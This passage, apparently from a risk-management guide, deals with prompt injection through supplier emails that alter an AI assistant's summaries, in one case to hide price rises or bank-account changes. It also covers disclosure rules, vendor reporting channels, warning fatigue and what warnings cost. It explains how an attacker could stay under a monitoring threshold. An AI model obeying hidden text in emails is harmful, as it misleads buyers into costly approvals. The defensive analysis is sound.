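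The company can keep the details of detection to the operators and the risk owners, because buyers and suppliers would do nothing differently if they had them, and a fraudster could use them. A fraudster who knew that the security team reacts to 60 hostile emails a month could send 15 on top of the usual 40 and stay below the trigger. One who had a list of the hiding methods that the scanner recognises could avoid them. A firm that licenses the assistant may need some of these details, under a duty of confidentiality.

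Once Article 13 applies, providers of high-risk systems in the EU will have to tell deployers about known and foreseeable circumstances that may affect cybersecurity. They won't be able to withhold the existence of a weakness, but the article doesn't expressly require them to give instructions that would let someone reproduce an attack. A vendor that has just learned of a weakness and has no control ready can use the VEX status "under investigation" to alert customers and give the details later.

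Outsiders also find weaknesses, but many vendors give them no way to report them. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that 36 per cent of the vendors it examined had no reporting channel, and only 18 per cent mentioned AI security in their policies. The policies treated prompt injection as in scope 71 per cent of the time, compared with 90 per cent for weaknesses described in traditional security terms. A residual-risk statement should therefore include a contact address and make clear that altered summaries can be reported. Otherwise, a supplier who notices one may assume that the company wants to hear only about stolen data.

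### Warnings that readers learn to ignore

The company could put a warning above every summary, but it would show 1,000 warnings a day, and only one in 5,000 would appear on a summary that a hostile email had altered. In Anthropic's study, testers caught fewer dangerous commands after they had seen many prompts, even though each prompt required a response. A warning above a summary doesn't require a response, so readers may start ignoring it even sooner, although the study didn't test such warnings.

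Putting warnings only on flagged emails would be more informative. In the monitoring example, software flags 5,000 emails a year, or 20 a day, including 40 of the 50 whose summaries were altered. One warning in 125 would therefore be on an altered summary. The other ten altered summaries would carry no warning, and buyers might trust them more as a result, so training should explain that an email without a warning can still be hostile.

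A warning should give the user a reason for caution and an action to take, such as "This email contains hidden text. Read the original before you reply." The general notice "AI can make mistakes" gives neither. When a screening step in Claude Code suspects an injection, it adds a warning to the material the model reads. The supplier-email company could show the buyer the same kind of alert. In Hossain and colleagues' study, reviewers with more information about a request approved fewer unsafe ones, which gives some reason to expect specific warnings to work better than general ones.

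Specific warnings still take time to act on. In that study, the median decision time with the most informative screen was 33 seconds. If each warning took that long, 20 a day would take 46 hours a year and cost about £1,840. The 40 altered summaries cost £60 each, or £2,400 in total, so the warnings would pay for themselves only if buyers caught at least 31 of those summaries. The case for the warnings is stronger if a single missed price rise could affect a year's contract.

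The company can check whether the warnings work by putting altered summaries on flagged test emails and recording how often buyers open the original. If few do, it should flag fewer emails or require buyers to open the original before they can approve a new price or bank account.
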